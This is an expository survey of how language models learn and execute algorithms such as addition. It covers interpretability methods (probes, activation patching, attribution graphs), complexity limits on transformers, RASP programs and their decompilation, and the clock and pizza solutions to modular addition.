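# How language models learn and execute symbolic algorithms: evidence from small controlled studies and from large models

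## What it means for a language model to execute an algorithm

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones use a design called the transformer. People use them to add numbers, parse sentences and follow chains of logic, though no programmer gave them a procedure for any of these tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's outputs from its internal parts, study what procedure, if any, a model has learned in training. Much of this work starts with simple problems such as 47 + 85.

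A model that continues "47 + 85 =" with 132 could have recalled the answer. The training text may have contained that sum, and since only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers exist, a network with billions of adjustable weights could store the answers to them all. The model could also have combined heuristics, which are rules that give or favour the right answer for some inputs only. One rule might be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives a number ending in 2, and another that the high forties plus the mid-eighties give a number from 128 to 137. Only 132 satisfies both rules, so the model could find the answer without working through the addition. Or the model could have carried, adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing 2 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) notes that this procedure combines two tasks,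 adding the digits in each column and carrying the one.

Carrying in addition is an algorithm in the strict sense, a fixed sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a stated type. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the looser textbook definition, a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs, which a large enough set of heuristics would also meet. The strict sense suits the dispute better because it is mostly about inputs that training did not cover. The stated type also matters, since a complete table of sums of two-digit numbers is always right for those numbers but useless for three-digit numbers.

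Correct answers on familiar sums don't show whether a model is recalling answers, using heuristics or carrying digits, because all three methods could score perfectly on a test of a thousand everyday sums. Testing longer numbers helps somewhat. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for a model to store, but overlapping heuristics might still give the right answer for most of the pairs a test samples. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that large models rely on sets of heuristics for arithmetic, even though no single heuristic is likely to work for every sum. To check a claim like that, researchers have to examine the model's internal computations.

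### From tokens to an answer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the vocabulary, 132 may be one token or three. Each token position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

In a typical layer, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. In "47 + 85 =", the vector at the equals sign initially contains no information about 47 or 85. Attention heads have to move that information there before an MLP at that position can combine the numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token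 in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then emits a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Training adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the training text gets a high probability. This objective rewards correct digits, whatever procedure produces them. It also makes addition awkward, because a model that writes a sum digit by digit in ordinary notation has to start on the left, while pupils add from the right. The first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, but 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000. A model that can't write intermediate steps must therefore work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

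### Reading the internal state

The oldest of the common tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's internal vectors. Suppose the quantity is whether the ones column produces a carry. The researcher runs the model on several thousand sums, saves the vector *h* at the equals sign after some layer, and labels each vector "carry" or "no carry". A linear probe, in the form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, then computes

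ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where training fits *W* and *b*, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on sums held back from its own training, the carry is decodable from the vector. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that a probe's high score leaves open whether the model uses the information the probe found. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network in which a probe finds information that the network does not use. The network takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, a probe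 on the first unit reads 3, the partial sum that a step-by-step adder would need, but changing that 3 to a 9 leaves the output at 6.

In a real model, a probe could find the carry in a vector simply because the digits 7 and 5 are both present there, and a flexible enough probe could work out the carry itself. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by also training the same probes on randomly assigned labels. In a model they had trained on logical inference, probes for the relation between single words scored near 100% at almost every layer, but they clearly beat their scores on random labels only in the last few layers. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the probes could memorise the word pairs in the lower layers.

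Causal probing uses a probe to remove or alter a property, such as a carry, in the model's vectors and then measures the change in the model's predictions. The edit may leave traces of the carry or damage other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore measures completeness, which is how fully the edit changes its target, and selectivity, which is how well it leaves other properties unchanged.

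The logit lens reads intermediate layers without a trained classifier. It applies the output matrix directly to the residual stream after a given layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the top prediction is 122 at layer 10 and 132 at layer 20, something between those layers probably corrected the tens digit. But the lens only detects what already resembles an output token, so it may miss a carried 1 that no layer represents that way. Like a probe, it also changes nothing in the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information it finds.

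### Changing the internal state

Activation patching intervenes on a model's internal state, whereas the logit lens reads it (*PatchLens*, 2026). Researchers replace an internal value with the value from another input and see whether the output follows. To apply the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) to the running example, researchers would first run the model on 47 + 85 and save its internal values. They would then run it on 41 + 85, which is 126 and needs no carry from the ones column, but this time overwrite one component's output, such as that of one MLP at the equals sign, with the saved value. They would record the change in the model's output, then repeat the process for every component of interest.

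The two sums share their tens digits and differ in the ones column, so the possible answers are informative:

| Answer after the patch | What the patched component appears to supply |
|---|---|
| 126 | nothing that distinguishes the two sums |
| 122 | the last digit of the answer, without the carry |
| 136 | the carry, without the last digit |
| 132 | both |

Real results are usually less tidy. The output tends to fall somewhere between the two unpatched runs, and researchers track shifts in the logits.

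The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying clean values into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that one head delivers the 7 and another the 5, and that the corrupted sum is 41 + 82. Restoring only the 7 gives 7 + 2, and restoring only the 5 gives 1 + 5, neither of which produces a carry. A search for sufficient components would therefore miss both heads, although corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the carry. A search for necessary components can miss a head that has a backup. In some models, backup heads take over when a researcher disables the main one, so corrupting the main head seems to do little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of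 the lost effect. Patching a late component can also mislead, because that component has already received everything computed before it. For example, patching the final vector at the equals sign restores 132 but doesn't show where the addition took place.

Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching can therefore show whether the head that carries the 7 influences the answer directly or through a particular MLP.

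Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the chosen prompts. If the prompts are two sums, patching does not detect components that handle both alike, such as any that register that the task is addition. The interpretation can also change with the metric or the way the input is corrupted, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

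### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons are often no better because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic therefore works with sparse features, which are learned units that often match a recognisable concept, with only a few active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's MLPs made of such features, penalising it for reconstructing the MLP outputs badly and for having too many features active. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts.

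For a single prompt, researchers add error terms to correct the difference between the replacement model and the original, and hold the attention patterns fixed. They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to the next. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the connection strength, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edge weights. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. For 47 + 85, a graph might show features for "ends in 7" and "ends in 5" contributing to a feature for "answer ends in 2". This pattern would be consistent with either a heuristic or one column of a carrying procedure.

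Once the error terms are added, the substitute reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two share a mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also had shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a model may run more than one procedure at once. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, which is a particular limitation for arithmetic. A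 graph can show that the 7 reached the equals sign but not why the attention head selected the 7, and lining up the right digits is a large part of column addition.

### Testing an algorithmic claim

Most of these tools produce a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out one task. Circuit faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. To measure it, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and check whether the model still adds correctly. The whole model would score perfectly on this measure, so a faithful circuit may include components the task doesn't need, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit. Faithfulness helps to establish which components carry out the task, but an algorithmic claim is about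 how they do it, and a faithful circuit could contain a lookup table.

The most direct test of how a model computes its answer is to intervene on an intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues describe this test for a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that some internal location holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the value at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The prediction must hold for every pair of inputs, because a single pair may fit more than one hypothesis. In the patching table above, a carry variable would explain the answer 136, but so would a rough-size heuristic, since 136 is the only number from 128 to 137 that ends in 6. Patching in the value from 17 + 15, which also carries but comes to 32, distinguishes the two. A carry variable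 would still change 126 to 136, while a size estimate would lower the answer to about 36.

Trained networks seldom pass the test for every pair, so the result is a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences contain words like "every" and "not every". A transformer that scored 88% on this task partly realised the causal structure of the logical procedure, while an older type of network that scored 46% showed no such structure.

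Errors are a second kind of evidence if the claim predicts them in advance. Recall should fail on rare pairs. The two heuristics above should produce answers that are off by ten but have the right last digit. A carrying procedure that checks only the neighbouring column should get 47 + 85 right but answer 3,456 + 6,544 with 9,900. Long runs of carries did cause errors in the early models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), and the remedy was to add more such cases to the training data.

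The remaining test is to give the model unfamiliar inputs, and it is the only one that doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers can lengthen the numbers, replace the digits with new symbols or reverse the order of the terms. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models adept at standard addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A, and takes such failures to imply reliance on surface patterns. That inference is reasonable for reversed terms, since any method of addition should give the same answer in either order, but weaker for new symbols, since a model might carry correctly and still misread the digits. Success is also ambiguous if the supposedly new inputs were in the training data.

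### The complaint about narrow tasks

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues judged in April 2024 that researchers had done "very limited work" on the mechanisms underlying reasoning in language models. They wanted to know when models rely on heuristics and when they actually reason. As an example, they cited a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, which found signs of a reasoning tree in the attention patterns of two model families, but only on simple synthetic problems.

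Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) presented a dataset of program-checked logic steps in a paper that first appeared in May 2025 as *FOL-Pretrain* and was later retitled *FOL-TRACES*. In the first version, they complained that progress was largely confined to small-scale studies or to shallow tasks such as basic arithmetic and grammatical pattern matching. They softened this in the later version, writing that purely symbolic tasks like arithmetic "can be too limited and detached from language" and that most benchmarks conflate heuristics with inference. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML the same year, Eberle and colleagues called studies of the algorithms that models learn "sparse" and blamed a research culture focused on improving performance through scale. They also found the existing results fragmented, and offered a case study of search on graphs as one way forward.

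The narrow focus is reasonable because for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed circuit may be genuine or, in the words of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, "merely a plausible-looking artifact". Addition has a known answer and a known procedure, which makes a prediction like 9,900 possible. Eberle and colleagues accept this constraint and ask for harder tasks that still have a verifiable solution. The complaint also combines three issues, the number of studies, the size of the models and the depth of the tasks, and a result can address one without addressing the others. For instance, the Dallas experiment used a commercial model, but it involved chaining two remembered facts, which falls far short of executing a procedure that works for every input.

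## What a transformer can compute in principle

A transformer's design limits the procedures it can execute, however it was trained. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups 100 times. A spectator can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap, which takes 100 consecutive steps. A transformer with 12 layers has only 12 consecutive steps to compute the answer. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, but the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

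### Eight swaps in three rounds

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, show that a transformer can follow such a process in far fewer layers than the process has steps. They study processes with a finite set of states *Q* and a fixed update rule,

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where σₜ is the input at step *t* and δ gives the new state. In the cup game, the state is the ball's position and each input is a swap. Column addition from the right also has this form, with the carry as the state.

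A network with *T* layers could imitate the spectator by handling one swap per layer. The shortcut instead combines the swaps with one another, which doesn't require the ball's position. Let *a* swap the left and middle cups, and let *b* swap the middle and right cups. Each swap gets a three-letter record of where a ball ends up if it starts on the left, in the middle or on the right. The record for *a* is MLR and the record for *b* is LRM. For the swaps *a, b, a, b, a, a, b, a*, neighbouring records combine as follows:

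| Round | Swaps per record | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | MLR, LRM, MLR, LRM, MLR, MLR, LRM, MLR |
| 1 | 2 | RLM, RLM, LMR, MRL |
| 2 | 4 | MRL, MRL |
| 3 | 8 | RLM |

The first record in round 1 covers *a* followed by *b*. A ball on the left goes to the middle and then to the right, so the record starts with R. The third record is LMR because two *a* swaps in a row cancel out. After round 3, one record covers all eight swaps, and a ball that started on the left ends up on the right.

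The pairs within a round don't depend on one another, so the network can combine them in parallel. Attention heads fetch the neighbouring record and an MLP merges the two. Each round doubles the number of swaps per record, so 1,000 swaps need only 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth of O(log *T*), meaning at most proportional to log *T*, is enough for *T* steps, with an MLP width of order |*Q*|². These shortcuts give the right answer for every input of the given length, so they are algorithms in the strict sense, even though they skip the spectator's steps.

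Some processes need even fewer layers. One layer is enough to compute parity at any length, that is, to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. An attention head averages over the whole string to get the share of 1s, and an MLP works out whether the count is even, although the MLP has to get wider as the number of possible counts grows. Liu and colleagues use a theorem from algebra that splits any finite-state process into elementary parts, much as an integer splits into primes. If the parts are all counters and memory cells, the process is called solvable, and the number of layers it needs doesn't depend on *T*. The three-cup game is solvable, but the five-cup game, in which swaps can produce all 120 orders, is not. Liu and colleagues prove that, given limits on width and numerical precision, no fixed number of layers can handle the five-cup game at every length unless two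 classes of problems called TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most theorists expect them to be different.

### The limit on one forward pass

TC⁰ comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates and should not be confused with the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside models. Its basic component is the threshold gate, which takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least *k* of them, or at most *k*, are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if there are constants *c* and *d*, and a circuit *C*ₙ of such gates for every large enough input length *n*, with

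size(*C*ₙ) ≤ *n*ᶜ and depth(*C*ₙ) ≤ *d*.

The circuits may get larger as the input grows, but not deeper. In the uniform version of the class, a single program with very little memory must generate the circuits for every input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have limited precision:

log-precision transformers ⊆ uniform TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ P.

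NC¹ allows the depth to grow with log *n* but restricts each gate to two inputs, and P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Intuitively, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a fixed number of gate levels can reproduce each one. Most theorists believe that uniform TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations in a single pass, or decide for every grammar and every string whether the grammar generates the string.

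The TC⁰ bound assumes limited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each number inside the model has O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. For 2,048 tokens, log₂ *n* is 11 bits, which is enough to identify any position in the text but far too few to store the text itself. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed infinite precision. Other proofs, which restricted each attention head to selecting a single position, found transformers too weak to tell whether most bits in a string are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound to precision far beyond practical use, so the exact assumption seems to matter little as long as precision is finite and doesn't grow too fast.

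Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that the bound is asymptotic and that transformers may solve hard problems easily when inputs are short. If each round of the pairwise method takes one layer, for example, 30 layers are enough for about a billion swaps. So if a large model loses track of the ball after 100 swaps, its fixed depth is probably not the reason.

Addition is well within the limit. A carry enters a column exactly when some column further right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. In 3,456 + 6,544, the ones column adds up to 10 and each of the others adds up to 9, so a carry reaches the front. A parallel circuit can check this for all columns at once instead of working from right to left. So a fixed number of layers doesn't force a model to use heuristics for addition instead of the exact algorithm.

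Writing out intermediate steps raises the limit on what a transformer can compute. The model runs again after every token it writes, so with *L* layers and *k* written tokens it does about *k* × *L* layers of sequential work. In the cup game, it could write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass would then need only the last position and the next swap, whether there are three cups or five. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup excludes decoders that condition on their own previous output, so the TC⁰ bound covers only a single pass.

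### A programming language for transformers

Membership in TC⁰ doesn't tell a researcher what procedure to look for in a model. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, therefore designed a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to a transformer's components. Its *select* operation compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, as an attention pattern does. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does with the information it moves. Elementwise operations transform each position separately, like an MLP. This program reverses a string:

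```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", *indices* is 0, 1, 2, and *length − indices − 1* is 2, 1, 0. The first line makes position 0 select position 2, position 1 select itself and position 2 select position 0. The second line fetches the letters from those positions, which gives "yeh". RASP computes the length by averaging a sequence that has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/3 for "hey", and taking the reciprocal. The program therefore needs two attention steps in a row, one to find the length and one to fetch the letters. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer can't add layers for a longer text.

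In 2023 Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can test interpretability tools on the resulting networks because they already know which algorithm each one runs. But the test may be too easy. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers use only all-or-nothing attention, and they often have more layers than necessary and much wider vectors than trained ones.

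A trained transformer may also solve a task differently from a program written for it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks for which they had written programs, then compared the models' attention patterns with the programs'. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the patterns matched only partially on reversal. On a harder counting task, a two-layer model reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns much like the program's, but Weiss and colleagues had trained it to reproduce those patterns as well as the answers.

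### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, use RASP to predict length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to achieve it when a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts how programs use positions, solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

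One of their examples is counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this at any length by looking up the two numbers, starting at the first, and adding 1 to the last number written until it reaches the second. A transformer that Zhou and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at length 100. The researchers could not write simple programs for ordinary addition or parity, and models did not generalise on those tasks until the researchers changed the input format and the written steps so that a short program existed. They call the conjecture phenomenological because they use it to predict on which tasks models will generalise, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

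The conjecture was weakened by RASP-L's lack of a complete formal definition, because a researcher who failed to find a short program could not prove that none existed. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with an extended form of C-RASP. In this dialect, a program counts the earlier positions that meet some condition and compares weighted sums of those counts. For example, it can check whether brackets are balanced by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

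Their theorem describes an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner picks a transformer that gives the right output on every input up to length *n*/2, while keeping a penalty close to its minimum. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also right on every input up to length *n* once *n* is large enough. Ordinary training doesn't search for a transformer in this way. The theorem also doesn't say how large *n* must be, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no method can compute the required length for every C-RASP program.

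Still, the theory predicts results that the TC⁰ bound cannot. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points to a set of tasks that are all in TC⁰, but length generalisation on them varied widely, in line with whether C-RASP could express them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) likewise notes that transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks outside C-RASP.

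### Turning trained models back into programs

If models generalise because they run short programs, it should be possible to extract those programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small GPT-2-style models with at most four layers. They trained each model on a single task with inputs of length under 50 and tested it on lengths 51 to 150.

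The method first rewrites the whole model as a program in another dialect of RASP. The rewriting is exact if the model's layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream, behaves like a fixed linear operation. The program can be very long, and a model with four layers and four heads per layer that finds the most frequent character in a string became 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with named operations such as "select the previous position". These steps reduced the program to three lines, which count each character and output the most common one. A one-layer model for the same task also reduced to three lines.

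Huang, Bakalova and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program made the same predictions as the model, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150. The results for the best model on each task were:

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
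| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The decompiled programs matched their models on about 95% of inputs on average. One program handles brackets nested up to four deep and lists the symbols that may come next at each point. It uses a single attention step that weights everything so far equally, which gives the proportion of each symbol. The marker at the start of the text appears once, so its proportion serves as the unit for counting. After the marker and "(()", the proportions are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The difference between opening and closing brackets equals one marker, so the current depth is one. Another opening bracket is allowed if the difference is less than four markers, and the string may end if the difference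 is zero. This is an algorithm for brackets nested up to four deep, and a model that had memorised its training strings would not be expected to contain it.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence, because a model that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, and a short program is unlikely to match erratic output. To check this, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer ones, and repeated the procedure on short inputs only. Three of the six could now be simplified in this way. So some models that don't generalise to longer inputs may well run a compact procedure within the training lengths.

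Generalising and running a readable program are also less closely linked across repeated training runs. The researchers trained ten models per task with different random seeds. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, none generalised but two could be decompiled. Named operations replaced only 34% of the *select* steps and 19% of the MLP operations in the programs, so the researchers had to interpret the rest from the numbers. Even so, the study comes much closer to identifying an algorithm than a test score does, because the extracted program has to reproduce the model's behaviour at lengths that were not in the training data.

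### Solutions that training may not find

A proof that a transformer can represent an algorithm shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find other weights that do equally well on the training data. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to follow 19 finite-state processes for 100 steps. For every process, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length, but training was unstable, and accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. On parity, the models also did worse when a string contained an unusual number of 1s. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models counted the 1s and had learned which counts were even, a method that would work only for counts common in training. Models trained to write down each state, with a bias towards attending to recent positions, kept perfect accuracy on longer parity strings.

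The decompilation study has similar cases. A single layer can compute parity, yet the best model scored 93.9% on the training lengths and 63.2% on lengths 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%. Binary addition needs only the parallel carry rule described above, but the best model got 50% of sums right at the training lengths and none at the longest. Theories of length generalisation try to explain such gaps by how simple a solution is for a transformer, but it's unclear how much simplicity can explain. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations chaotically at first, so training won't necessarily find a short RASP program easily, even if one exists. Results on counting, which has a short RASP program, support this. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten counting models with identical settings but different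 random seeds, and only one generalised to longer inputs.

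## Small transformers trained on arithmetic

Researchers can train a small transformer on a single task and examine its weights to see which solution training produces. Arithmetic suits this approach because researchers know every correct answer and can generate as many examples as they like. The most studied case is modular addition, which wraps around as the hours do on a clock. A meeting that starts at 7 o'clock and lasts 8 hours ends at 3, so 7 + 8 = 3 (mod 12). Modular addition has no carries, and researchers can test a model on every possible input.

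### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The input was two numbers from 0 to 112, each a single token, followed by an equals sign, and the model had to output the sum as a single token. The model had four attention heads, an MLP with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero during training.

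The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues found the explanation in the vectors the model assigns to the numbers. These vectors place the numbers around circles, giving the number *a* the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The frequency *w* equals 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* sets the spacing between consecutive numbers on the circle. The model relied on five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

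A clock face shows how one circle works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The model has coordinates instead of angles, but it can calculate the coordinates of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

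For 7 and 8 these come to 0 and 1, the coordinates of 3 o'clock. The model then gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. On a clock face where the right answer is 3, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on the input, so the model can store them in its output weights.

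If the 113 numbers were in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, too close to tell apart reliably. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. Most of the model's five circles place neighbouring numbers far apart, so if the circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues compared it with the model's weights and then edited the model. The matrix that turns MLP outputs into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the MLP's output closely followed the sine or cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*). Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the loss, which measures prediction error, but deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the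 ten directions from the MLP's output made the model worse than uniform guessing. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

The procedure is therefore an algorithm for a small, finite set of inputs, and the model applies it to pairs it never saw in training. The evidence for this is more complete than for most claims about trained networks.

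Nanda and colleagues then repeated two of the edits throughout training. For about the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies did no harm, so the model was relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, although its test score had hardly changed, so the circular method was forming alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped suddenly only at this stage. A test score can therefore be a poor guide to when a model acquires an algorithm.

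The delay also depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and they found no gap between training and test performance when the model had enough data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained models on only 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, because models given a larger share generalise without the delay. Generalisation may not be permanent. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies a later collapse in generalisation, which it calls anti-grokking, in a one-layer model of the same size.

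### Clocks and pizzas

To compute the products in these identities, the model must multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because the attention weights depend on the input and multiply the values that a head moves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input and so can't multiply in this way. The constant-attention models also reached perfect accuracy, and many arranged the numbers in circles too.

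Zhong and colleagues called the procedure described above the clock, and the one they found in a constant-attention model the pizza. The pizza averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, on the same line through the centre. All pairs that sum to 3 (mod 12) have their midpoints on this line, and every other sum has its own line. The model only needs to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. The MLP can do this using absolute values, so attention doesn't need to multiply anything.

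The pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the pizza's score includes this weakness:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is close to 1 when *a* and *b* are neighbours on the circle and 0 when they are opposite each other. Using several circles can compensate for this, since numbers opposite on one circle may be close on another. The pizza model got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

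When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention model, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. In the model with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues then trained models with different mixtures of the two types of attention. The algorithm they learned changed sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. All the models compared had perfect accuracy, so their answers alone could not have revealed the difference.

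Many models fitted neither description. Of the one-layer models that solved the task, only 34% had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues classed as circular, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for models with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhong and colleagues used a strict threshold and included unusual attention settings. But the well-understood solutions could be a minority of those that training can produce.

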